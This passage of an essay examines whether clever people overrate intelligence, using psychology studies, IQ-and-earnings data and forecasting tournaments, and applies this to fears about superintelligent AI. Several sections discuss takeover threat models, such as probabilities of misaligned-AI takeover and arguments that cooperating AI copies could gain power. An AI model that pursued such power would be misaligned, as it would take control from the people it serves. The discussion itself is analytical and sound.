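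In the first, 32 undergraduates drew cards to decide whether they would play a therapist in front of the others or only watch, with half in each group. Before the performance, everyone read about Beth, a successful therapist who was tall, was the youngest in her family, had good grades, had done well on the verbal part of the SAT (the American college entrance test), and had joined and led student activities. They rated how much each fact had helped her, then gave the same facts about themselves. The students who were about to perform rated the attributes they had 0.47 standard deviations higher than the ones they lacked. The observers rated the attributes they had 0.14 standard deviations lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

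In the second experiment, Dunning and colleagues threatened some students' opinion of their own intelligence. They gave 24 students word puzzles, such as finding the word that goes with "elephant", "lapse" and "vivid" ("memory"). They said the puzzles measured a fixed intellectual ability and would soon appear in the entrance tests for law, medical and graduate schools. Some students got easy puzzles and were told they had scored in the top 15% nationally. The others got hard ones and were told they were in the bottom 30%. Then, supposedly as a favor to a graduate student, everyone rated how much various attributes had helped somebody stay married for 25 years. Students who had failed rated the attributes they had as 0.67 standard deviations more helpful than the ones they lacked. For those who had succeeded, the gap was only 0.11.

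The third experiment used the same puzzles with 20 students, who then judged strangers from lists of five traits. One stranger had traits the student had claimed in a questionnaire a week or two earlier, and another had traits the student had denied having. After failing the puzzles, students rated the stranger who resembled them 1.1 points higher than the other on a seven-point scale, averaged over leadership, creativity, likely success in marriage and two other qualities. After succeeding, they rated the two about equally.

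These are large effects from very small samples. Dunning and colleagues say they had meant each group as a first wave, but stopped when they checked the results and found them already statistically significant. They took this as a sign of how strong the effect was. But researchers who check early and stop once a result is significant will get more false positives, and two of the three results barely reached significance. The statistic comparing the two groups was 4.37 in the second experiment, where it had to exceed about 4.35, and 4.42 in the third, where it had to exceed 4.41. Since all three experiments point the same way and agree with Kunda's, the tendency is probably real, but they don't give a reliable estimate of its size.

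The experiments only partly replicated Kunda's findings. Kunda had found self-serving theories of marriage in people who had not been threatened. Dunning and colleagues found almost none in students who had just done well or were only watching, and said this surprised them. They had no neutral group, so they could not tell whether success had removed a bias that people usually have.

### From marriage to intelligence

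Some of Dunning's earlier research, which the 1995 paper summarizes, is more relevant to the claim that clever people overrate intelligence. People who call themselves ambitious and persistent think these traits matter more for leadership than other people do, and people who call themselves friendly think the same about friendliness. The bias appears mainly where people can choose their own definition of success. Hardly anyone overrates their own punctuality, because everyone knows what being punctual involves. "Power" and "achieving goals" are at least as vague as leadership, so clever people can easily define them in ways that favor cleverness.

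These experiments don't show whether people overrate the traits they are proud of, or by how much, because there was no right answer to compare the ratings with. They show that people disagree in a self-serving way about what matters, but not which of them is mistaken. They also didn't isolate intelligence. Beth's SAT score and grades come close to measuring it, but Dunning and colleagues averaged them with her height, birth order and student activities. The experiments are even further from showing that somebody who overrates a trait in a therapist would overrate it in a machine and change a forecast accordingly.

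The results also fit poorly with the most common explanation of why clever people might overrate intelligence. Kelly and Rao think that people generalize from their success, but in the second and third experiments, the bias appeared in students who had just failed at an intellectual task and not in those who had just succeeded. This slightly supports Elkus, who suspects that the belief expresses the hopes of clever people who feel unappreciated. The support is only slight because the students had failed minutes earlier, while Rao is describing a conviction that takes a career to form.

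Dunning and colleagues mention another explanation that would suit Kelly and Rao better. People who learned to drive in Boston have a different idea of a good driver from people who learned on country roads, because they have met different problems. Similarly, a programmer who has spent twenty years in a trade where the cleverest people do best has learned something true about that trade, and might apply it to politics or war without any wish to feel important. Kunda (1990) noted in a review that some theorists had given up on separating the two kinds of explanation, because either could account for any given result. Critics need the explanation from self-esteem only if they accuse clever people of vanity, since the explanation from experience is enough to support the claim that clever people misjudge intelligence.

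### Do most people underrate intelligence?

If people favor the traits they have, people who don't think of themselves as clever should underrate cleverness. There is some sign of this. *Selection Myths*, by Fisher, Risavy and colleagues, cites research by Caprar and others on students who were learning that tests of general mental ability predict job performance. Students with lower grades resisted the finding more. If both groups flatter themselves, we should expect clever people to rate intelligence more highly than others do, and the truth could lie between the two groups' ratings or outside them.

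Rynes, Colbert and Brown (2002), in *HR Professionals' Beliefs about Effective Human Resource Practices*, compared the beliefs of personnel professionals with research in their field. They sent 5,000 professionals a list of statements about research findings to mark as true, false or uncertain, and 959 replied. Their beliefs differed most from the research on hiring. According to Fisher and colleagues, fewer than 20% of the respondents knew that intelligence predicted job performance better than either conscientiousness or a person's values. Rynes and colleagues concluded that practitioners had far less faith in intelligence tests than the research justified.

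Other researchers found much the same in the Netherlands, Australia, Finland, South Korea and Spain. Nearly two decades after the original study, Fisher and colleagues repeated the part about hiring with 453 personnel staff in the United States and Canada. Only 17.9% rejected the false statement that companies do better by screening applicants for values than for mental ability, and 52.7% believed that emotional intelligence predicts performance better than IQ does. More than a fifth thought that a skilled handwriting analyst could help. Respondents with more education did no better on the list as a whole, which counts slightly against the idea that schooling teaches people to overrate intelligence.

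Some of this apparent underrating may come from the way the researchers asked. Every statement about hiring was false, and people who expect a mixture of true and false statements will accept some of the false ones. Three of the ten statements that Fisher and colleagues used also compared mental ability with another trait, so a manager who thought intelligence very important could still get those three wrong by ranking conscientiousness, values and emotional intelligence above it. Fisher and colleagues marked the answers partly against a well-known 1998 research review, but HumRRO's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?* (2022) reported that new research had reopened the question. If mental ability predicts performance less well than the older research suggested, some of the managers were less wrong than they seemed.

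Personnel staff may instead overrate how well employers can predict job performance. Fisher and colleagues asked them how much of the variation in performance an employer could predict at the time of hiring, and the average answer was 59.6%. The best combination of tests in the 1998 review, a mental ability test with an integrity test, accounted for 42%. Respondents who said they ran their own studies of how well hiring methods work gave an average of 63.9%, compared with 56.3% for those who didn't. These respondents are paid to be good at choosing people, so they may be showing the tendency that Kunda found, but that is only a guess without answers from people in other jobs.

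Teachers might seem more likely than managers to prize intelligence. In 2020, the psychologist Russell Warne and his student Jared Burton published a survey that included 200 American teachers. According to a summary in Stewart-Williams's *In Case You Missed It…*, over 85% of the teachers thought it too simplistic to measure intelligence with a single score such as an IQ. Almost 85% endorsed the theory of multiple intelligences, which divides intelligence into several separate abilities. Almost 40% thought that "street smarts" mattered more for success in life than intelligence did.

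The summary calls all these beliefs "completely incorrect", which is too harsh. Whether one score is too simple depends on how it is used. Whether the belief about street smarts is wrong depends on what "intelligence" means. If it means the ability to reach goals, it includes a talent for handling people and avoiding trouble, which IQ tests mostly miss. Even in the narrower sense that IQ tests measure, the survey does not show that most teachers underrate intelligence, because almost 40% put street smarts first and about 60% did not.

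Psychologists who study mental tests also owe their careers to the importance of what the tests measure. Anyone who distrusts programmers on this subject because of a similar stake should distrust the psychologists too, and would then have to reject the standard by which the managers and teachers were wrong. Looking at what the tests predict makes more sense.

Taken at face value, the surveys suggest that people who think highly of IQ are closer to the truth about hiring than the average personnel manager is. That weakens any version of the charge in which ordinary people judge intelligence soundly and clever people overrate it. It does little to support the expectation that a superintelligence would talk its way past every government on earth, since someone could be right about hiring and still be wrong about that.

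### Clever people who disagreed about AI

Cegłowski's title suggests that smart people are especially likely to fall for the idea of a dangerous superintelligence. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which two groups of presumably smart people argued about such dangers. One group was made up of specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects, and the other of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the 169 participants made their forecasts between June and October and could earn money by persuading one another.

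The specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. According to the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely.

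So the idea doesn't persuade all smart people, and not all good forecasters reject it. A reader of the summary pointed to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. Thirteen of its members had put the chance of a takeover by a misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no catastrophe happened before such an AI existed. The two questions differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap between 2% and 25%.

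The specialists were not a random sample of experts on AI or any other subject. About 42% of those in the tournament had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Specialists could fear AI without overrating intelligence, since some may have entered the field because they already feared AI and others may have come to fear it through friends.

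Superforecasters disagreed with nuclear specialists almost as sharply, in proportion, as they did with AI specialists. According to a reader of the institute's announcement who cited the full report, nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction through nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, and superforecasters put it at 0.074%. The specialists' figure is about seven times as high. For extinction through AI, the specialists' figure is about eight times as high, though the gap in percentage points is much larger. Yet nobody accuses nuclear specialists of overrating intelligence. Participants who gave high odds for one kind of disaster also tended to give high odds for the others. Most of this pattern probably comes from something more general than a belief in the power of intelligence, such as a readiness to take remote dangers seriously.

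Hardly anyone changed their mind during the tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when their forecasts could not soon be proved wrong. The participants most convinced of the danger from AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were. This looks rather like the weakness that Cegłowski actually described, for long chains of reasoning about things nobody can yet test. It would also fit a belief that intelligence can do almost anything, because that belief only affects forecasts for the time when machines are intelligent enough.

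By September 2025 the institute could check some of the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions, including four about AI. Three asked how well language models would do on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Both groups underestimated AI on all four, the superforecasters by more:

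| Outcome | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test score (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| General knowledge test score (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Reading comprehension test score (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the superforecasters had assigned a probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the specialists 24.6%. This is a clear win for the specialists, though the four questions concerned the same wave of progress and so are not independent tests. They also differ from the question Kelly and Cegłowski raised. All four concern skill at abstract problems, and a forecaster could have predicted every score correctly while being quite wrong about how much power that skill would bring.

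Some of the superforecasters' calm about AI came from doubting that very capable machines would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labor or would change the economy as profoundly. When the institute asked them to suppose that AI on roughly this scale did arrive by then, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction, to over 1.5%. That is still about half the specialists' estimate, which did not assume such AI would arrive. So even if the superforecasters had been right about the speed of progress, they would probably still have disagreed with the specialists about what the machines would do. They may have thought intelligence was less powerful, or been more confident that people could keep the machines harmless. The institute compared participants by expertise and accuracy, not by how much they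 thought intelligence could achieve.

Specialists were not better at forecasting technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists were also less accurate about how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. They expected more from both AI and climate technology than the superforecasters did, and were right about AI but wrong about climate technology. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and predicting no change would have been more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts in either group. The institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views about human extinction, so the results do not show that people who worry about extinction have better or worse judgment than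 those who don't.

Worry about AI extends beyond clever people. Polls in 2026 found it widespread among the American public, most of whom don't owe their status to solving abstract problems. But they may be worrying about their jobs or their children's schoolwork rather than a superintelligence, and their answers about extinction depend heavily on the wording. When the institute asked members of the public to give the risk as odds, such as one in a thousand, rather than a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million.

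## How far does intelligence carry people?

Surveys can identify people who have faith in intelligence, but checking whether they overrate it requires evidence of what intelligence helps people achieve. Psychologists and economists have compared the test scores of hundreds of thousands of people with their later achievements. The scores measure intelligence in the narrowest sense. The achievements are usually good ratings from a boss, high pay or a senior post, which are rough measures of power.

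Researchers usually report the connection as a correlation. A correlation of 0 means one quantity doesn't help predict the other, and a correlation of 1 means it predicts the other perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other.

### Doing a job well

The best-known figure is a correlation of 0.51 between general mental ability and job performance, from a 1998 review by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. It means that ability accounts for about a quarter of the variation in performance. The review also supplied much of the standard against which personnel managers seemed to underrate intelligence.

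*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) traces how Hunter arrived at a correlation of 0.51 between aptitude scores and job performance. In hundreds of studies over several decades, the US Employment Service had given workers an aptitude test and asked their supervisors to rate them. For jobs of medium complexity, the average correlation between score and rating was 0.28. Hunter raised this to 0.36 by correcting for the unreliability of the ratings, then to 0.51 by correcting for range restriction.

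Range restriction means that the people who hold a job vary less than the people who might apply for it. On a professional basketball team, height is a poor guide to who plays best because nobody is short. It would be a much better guide if the team had to take everyone who tried out.

Sackett and colleagues accept the formula for this correction but not Hunter's use of it. The employers had chosen these workers through interviews or other methods, not by their aptitude test scores. Those methods would have narrowed the range of scores only to the extent that they favored the same people as the test. The highest correlations Sackett and colleagues found between different hiring methods were around 0.5. Even with a correlation that high, the workers' scores would be at least 90% as spread out as the applicants', provided the employer hired more than one applicant in ten. Hunter had assumed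 they were only about two-thirds as spread out. Without his correction, and with other American and European studies included, the estimate fell to 0.31, and the share of the variation that goes with ability fell from 26% to about 10%.

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that nobody needs to guess how far the range had narrowed, because the test's manual gives the spread of scores in every sample. Hunter had found it narrower than in the whole working population. Hiring is only one possible reason for this, since people also drift toward jobs that suit them, and employers dismiss the worst workers and promote the best. Applicants for a particular job may vary less than the whole working population, but Ones and Viswesvaran cite Sackett's own earlier research, which puts the difference at only about 10%. If we reduce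 Hunter's correction by that much, the standard formula raises his 0.36 to about 0.46.

The right figure depends partly on what one wants to know. An employer wants to know how well a test will separate applicants. Judging how much intelligence matters in life requires comparing people across the whole range, including those who would never have applied. For that purpose some correction is reasonable, and 0.31 is probably too low. But any such correction assumes that the pattern among people who got the job would continue among people who didn't, which the same data can't confirm.

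Studies from this century give lower figures still. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* pools 153 samples with 40,740 people and finds a correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. In a 2023 follow-up to their paper, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues relay one possible explanation, which is that supervisors now also reward helpfulness because factory jobs have given way to teamwork. Ones and Viswesvaran, who had seen only an early version of the analysis, think intelligence should matter more in modern jobs, because they require more learning. They suspect that once most psychologists agreed that ability matters, researchers disproportionately published studies that found exceptions or promoted rival tests.

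Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* (2023), objects that Sackett and colleagues did not account for how complex each job was. He and some of the other critics continued the argument in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025). But both sides think that intelligence helps people do their jobs, and they disagree only about how much.

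Such comparisons can also understate what intelligence does. Sackett and colleagues now rank tests of job knowledge above tests of mental ability. Ones and Viswesvaran reply that mental ability is a main reason some people know more about their jobs than others. Sackett and colleagues themselves describe ability as a very strong predictor of how well people learn in education and training. A critic who says success comes from knowledge rather than intelligence may therefore be describing one way intelligence contributes to success.

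### Earning a lot

Intelligence predicts income less well than it predicts education. *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success*, by the sociologist Tarmo Strenze (2007), combined studies that tested people's intelligence and then followed them through life. Intelligence correlated at more than 0.5 with education but only about 0.2 with income. It did not predict success much better than school grades or parents' social position did.

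An average over everyone could hide diminishing returns near the top. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared 59,000 Swedish men's scores on the army's compulsory test, taken at 18 or 19, with their wages over eleven years around the age of 40. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, which corresponds to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

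Similarly, differences in occupational prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament had nothing to do with their cognitive ability, according to Linköping University (2023).

Luck could produce a plateau like this. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a mathematical model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which each success makes the next one more likely. Very able people often succeed without early luck, so it adds little to their record. Moderately able people are much more common, and the lucky ones among them can outnumber the very able at the top. Extreme success can therefore be a worse sign of ability than moderate success.

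Even so, the very able people in this model do well. The plateau appears when we look at how clever successful people are. If we look instead at how successful clever people become, we may find that more ability keeps bringing more success. Critics who point to mediocre people in high positions are starting with the successful, but the factual claim is about how much cleverness helps the people who have it.

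The plateau may also be specific to Sweden. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) makes the same comparison for more than 300,000 Finnish men. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish results closely resemble the Swedish ones. Within the top tenth, the average score rises more and more steeply with earnings. Of the men in the top 1%, 29% had scored in the highest of the army's nine bands. The true rise may be steeper still, because the Finnish records replace the very highest wages with a single typical figure.

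Terviö could not explain why Sweden was different. One possibility was that rich Swedes take more of their income in forms that don't count as wages. Another was that future high earners in Sweden had put less effort into the test.

Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg then studied over 350,000 men in Finland and as many in Norway. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reports that they found nearly the same pattern in both countries, with the steepest rise at the top. The Swedish sample was much smaller, and Wash Park Prophet (2023) points out that its top 1% contained only about 590 men. The evidence as a whole is against a general plateau, but all of it concerns men in Nordic countries, where pay is unusually equal.

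The results for top earners' intelligence are more similar across the three countries. In Finland and Norway, men in the top 1% of earners scored on average one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings, which is close to the Swedish level. About one person in six scores that high. The Finnish army also gives a personality test that covers traits such as self-confidence and the wish to lead, and Terviö found that these scores rise with earnings in much the same way as intelligence scores do.

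High test scores seem to matter more for invention than for salaries, so intelligence will look more powerful to people who judge it by its effect on technology. Terviö cites a Finnish study in which about 7% of the men with the highest scores for visual and spatial reasoning were inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

### Getting to the top

Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer used Swedish army test results to study chief executives in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018). The typical chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability and the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, personality and height. Many other managers had an equally good combination and never ran a large company, so these traits help but don't come close to guaranteeing the job.

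*Who Becomes a Politician?*, by Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and colleagues (2017), found that Swedish politicians also scored higher on intelligence tests than the people they represent. They scored higher than their own siblings too, so a privileged family can't be the whole explanation. Sweden may choose its politicians unusually well, but the finding is evidence against the idea that the kind of intelligence that tests measure is useless in politics.

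In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017), John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Keith Simonton compared the intelligence test scores of 379 middle managers with ratings of their leadership by the people around them. The ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. Simonton had predicted such a peak, on the theory that people find it hard to follow a leader much cleverer than they are.

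This goes beyond diminishing returns, since past a certain point more intelligent managers got worse ratings. But few managers scored far above 120, so the decline is based on a small number of people. The ratings also measure colleagues' opinions of the managers, not what the managers achieved.

### Why physicists don't run the world

In an essay of 16 May 2026, Dwarkesh Patel suggests that extreme power may correlate even less with skill at abstract problems than with height. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled us, because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. In his view, real power depends more on having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump has it because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives him authority.

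Patel is right that physicists don't run the world, but this is weaker evidence about intelligence than it seems. Suppose intelligence and power both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.3, about the figure Sackett and colleagues give for intelligence and job performance. We can then find the average intelligence of people at a given level of power by multiplying that level by the correlation. People three standard deviations above average in power, a level about one person in 740 reaches, would average 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 standard deviations above average in intelligence, or an IQ of about 114. About one in six of them would have an IQ below 100.

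Yet intelligence helps at every level in this example. Someone with an IQ of 145 has about a 1 in 70 chance of becoming that powerful, compared with about 1 in 1,200 for someone with an IQ of 100. Few people at the top are brilliant mainly because brilliant people are rare. But the average person with an IQ of 145 is only 0.9 standard deviations above the mean in power, which is ahead of about four people in five, and very few people with that IQ run anything large.

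The example comes fairly close to the Nordic figures for earnings. On a bell curve, the top 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, so a correlation of 0.3 would put their average intelligence about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. The actual figure is about 1.

So intelligence can be useful even if rulers are unexceptional, though the arithmetic can't show that intelligence causes anyone's rise. Children of rich parents may get both better schooling and better connections, which would produce a correlation even if intelligence did nothing. A correlation of 0.3 also leaves 91% of the variation in power to other things, such as ambition, charm, family and luck. The critics are right about this, and the cleverest person in a room usually won't end up in charge of it.

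A reader who replied on Patel's website made a similar point without the numbers, arguing that power can select for other traits and still depend strongly on intelligence. The reader asked whether Trump would achieve more with ten extra IQ points, and whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. Nobody can answer the first question. As for the second, people with the lowest scores were almost absent among top earners in Finland and Norway, which suggests that intelligence is partly an entry requirement.

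### Clever people and clever countries

Patel also argues that intelligence does more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that IQ correlates only modestly with income among individuals but strongly with how well nations do. Patel attributes the difference to spillovers, the benefits that one person's intelligence brings to others. He says smarter societies save and cooperate more, and can build things like semiconductors that need many people to work together. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave. But Britain had many people like him, and Patel thinks they helped it acquire an empire.

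Spillovers exist, since inventors usually collect only a fraction of what their inventions are worth. But the two correlations are poor evidence for them, because averaging tends to raise a correlation even without spillovers. Luck and connections make incomes vary widely among people of equal ability, and these differences largely cancel out when averaged over millions of people. It would be better evidence if an extra IQ point went with a larger increase in a nation's average income than in one person's income within that nation. Even that wouldn't show that higher IQ caused the higher income, since rich countries can afford the schools and food that raise test scores. Other advantages may also have contributed, such as the coal, banks and navy of Trevithick's Britain.

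Patel concludes from this that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and that no single AI will outthink everyone. The reader who asked about Trump's IQ accepts this but is not reassured. Like Gray with his rack of Einsteins, the reader points out that an AI that can copy itself is already a group.

The reader on the Effective Altruism Forum who warned Patel about thousands of cooperating copies of one AI argued that the copies might not gain power the way people do. People have different abilities and someone has to bring them together, so power goes to whoever is best placed to direct others. The copies might already share their goals and abilities, in which case they would not need a leader like Trump to unite them. The reader also argued that communities with more collective intelligence generally get their way over others if they have the physical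 means to use it.

Both readers mostly accept Patel's account of how people gain power, but doubt that machines would have to gain it in the same way. Copies of an AI might not need to win one another's trust, but as long as people own the factories and command the armies, the copies would need people's trust or a way to do without it. Patel's own forecast is not very comforting either, because most people could lose control of their future if automated firms outcompeted all others, even if no machine were a mastermind.

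### Are other people the right comparison?

All these studies compare people with other people. Those who fear superintelligence often say this is the wrong comparison, because people hardly differ from one another in intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in *The Power of Intelligence* (2007) that people hear the word "intelligence" and think of book learning, when they should think of what separates humans from other animals. He mocked the saying that success takes more than intelligence, since charisma also comes from the brain. By his definition, intelligence includes Trump's feel for a crowd, and chimpanzees have far less of it than people do.

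Comparing humans only with each other is range restriction on a larger scale. Height seems unimportant within a basketball team because everyone on it is tall, and intelligence may seem unimportant among humans because nearly everyone has a human brain. A correlation also depends on how much other things vary. If everyone inherited the same wealth and connections, intelligence would account for more of the differences in power, although it would be no more useful than before. We therefore can't infer from a correlation of 0.3 among people how much power a mind far outside the human range would have.

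But Yudkowsky's argument has the same weakness as Hunter's correction, because it extends a pattern beyond the data. Like Gray's comparison with mice, the comparison with chimpanzees includes no case above the human range. Humans also differ from chimpanzees in many ways besides individual intelligence.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks that culture matters most among those other differences. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he attributes human dominance to culture, by which he means the knowledge and skills that people copy from one another and improve over many generations. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, claims that the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans is "small to none". People copy nearly everything clever that they do, including counting to a hundred. The Romans were no less intelligent than later Europeans,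 but they never invented the numerals we use today. European explorers starved in the Arctic because they did not know what the Inuit knew about hunting, clothing and building igloos.

This supports Cegłowski's view that intelligence is spread across a whole civilization, and if it is right, the comparison with chimpanzees can't show what a cleverer machine could do. But "small to none" goes too far. The essay itself says that humans evolved larger brains, longer childhoods and a strong instinct to imitate, all of which helped them absorb culture. Chimpanzees raised in human homes did not learn to talk. Learning from others is a mental ability, and apparently a very valuable one. Henrich gives good reason to think that it brings little power to an individual without a society to learn from, but not that differences in mental ability are unimportant.

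His account is also less reassuring about AI than it first appears. *Limits to Learning* likens training language models on human writing to the imitation that made humans successful. These models start with much of the culture that the castaways on *Gilligan's Island* could not take with them.

According to the essay, the difficulty will come once there is nothing left to copy. To learn something new, a mind has to try things and find out which fail, and greater intelligence does not supply those results. Programs that learned Go by playing against themselves avoided this difficulty because they could produce as much data as they needed. Mathematics is similar because a machine can check a proof without waiting for an experiment. That may be part of why AI has gone beyond human knowledge in mathematics sooner than in most other fields.

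The essay presents a choice between an IQ of 200 and immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years. Most people would probably do better with the papers. But somebody has to produce those papers, and how much sooner a superintelligence could do it depends on how much of the work is thinking rather than waiting for results.

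## Which problems does more thinking fail to solve?

Some people who doubt that smarter machines will achieve much may think intelligence can't rise far above the human level. Others may expect machines to become vastly smarter but think something other than a shortage of intelligence is holding up a cure for cancer.

### Can intelligence keep rising?

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated the limits of intelligence in Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. By this definition, a basketball tactic that is clever when a team wants to win is stupid when it wants to lose. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will build "better and better gadgets" but never an all-purpose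 superintelligence.

Aaronson admitted that he couldn't define superintelligence and instead gave the example of a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. If it started with what Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Thousands of copies of this program, along with thousands of equally fast versions of John von Neumann and Jane Austen, would soon dominate the world's intellectual life, and Aaronson thought that was enough to call them superintelligent.

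Pinker answered that Einstein was not as brilliant on subjects other than physics, where his proposals included a world government. He also thought speed would help little, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, and searching through them a thousand times faster would still take far too long. Aaronson pointed out that his program already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through that search, and the speed would add to it. He was right, but Pinker also objected that data arrive "at a rate set by the world", which is harder to answer. Einstein built relativity largely on results that other people already had, but astronomers then needed a solar eclipse, in 1919, to check his prediction about how gravity bends starlight, and a faster Einstein would also have had to wait for an eclipse.

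*More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* records how Aaronson and Pinker continued the argument a month later. The writer Sarah Constantin had noticed that Pinker defends *g*, the statistical factor behind IQ scores, and asked why it couldn't extend beyond the human range. Pinker compared *g* to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines often have better sound systems, so a single rating is informative, but nobody can design a supercar by imagining a higher rating. He added that simple programs could already beat people at parts of an IQ test in the 1970s. Aaronson replied that the width of the birth canal and the brain's need for energy had limited human intelligence, and that evolution never selected anyone for ability in algebraic number theory. He saw no reason to think that people were anywhere near the physical limit of intelligence.

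Pinker was right that a score doesn't explain how anything works, and Brock was still making a similar complaint in December 2026. But Pinker expected success to come from engineering aimed at one problem at a time, and developers have since built general-purpose models that write software, hold conversations and prove theorems. In 2022 Aaronson listed original mathematical proofs among the things that would show by 2030 how far language models could go, and AI produced them well before then. The models are still much better at some tasks than at others, so no single number describes them. But a machine could surpass people one task at a time, without having more of any single quantity.

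### Waiting for results

Kelly's 2008 post on The Technium argues that thought alone can't answer some questions, such as how cells age. Reading all the scientific literature and reflecting on it wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't yet contain the necessary facts. He also thinks physicists a thousand times as smart as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, because nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism. Kelly expected a superintelligence to speed up science, but not to replace the experiments.

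Suppose thinking takes a share *p* of the time a project needs, and waiting for results takes the rest. If a machine thinks *k* times as fast, the project takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*k* of the original time. However large *k* becomes, the project can't go more than 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. If thinking takes half the time, unlimited thinking speed only doubles the pace, and a tenfold gain is possible only if thinking takes at least nine tenths of the time.

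This calculation assumes that a smarter scientist would run the same experiments at the same speed. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, disputes that, arguing that a superintelligence could make experiments faster and smaller, run many at once, and choose more useful ones. It describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a liter of each. A better mind might also need only ten experiments to learn what a lesser one would learn from a thousand.

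The essay collects discoveries that people could have made much earlier. Assyrian craftsmen had lenses about 2,700 years ago, but nobody saw a cell through a microscope until the 17th century. The Romans had everything they needed for a hot-air balloon, yet the first one on record flew in 1783. If people overlooked these things for so long, they may be overlooking others now. But a microscope requires much more than a crude lens, and the essay concedes that some ancient inventions may have needed a larger and more stable society before anyone could develop them. We also choose such examples with hindsight, knowing which of many untried ideas would have worked.

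*Think Twice* is less convincing about speed. It argues that it would be absurd to think minds running ten million times as fast as ours might make little difference to science. For such a mind, a cell culture that takes a week would seem to take about 190,000 years. A faster machine would spend a larger share of its time waiting, unless it also found a way to need fewer cultures.

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), tried to estimate how much faster science could go. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has an interest in high estimates and is just the sort of person whom critics suspect of worshipping intelligence. Yet he writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and lists five things that limit what it can achieve:

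- the speed of the outside world, including cells, hardware and other people
- a lack of data
- complexity that makes some systems unpredictable
- laws, habits and other constraints that people impose
- the laws of physics

Amodei borrows an idea from economics to argue that we should ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period. An air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He agrees with Kelly about particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. He thinks a superintelligence might do little better, except by helping to build a bigger accelerator sooner.

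That exception is important to his view, because he expects other things to limit intelligence severely at first but expects it to find ways around many of them later. For instance, it might develop laboratory methods that replace some experiments on live animals. He predicts that millions of copies of a very capable AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He is very skeptical that they could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A tenfold gain would be hard to get from a single chain of experiments, but laboratories can work on many chains at once.

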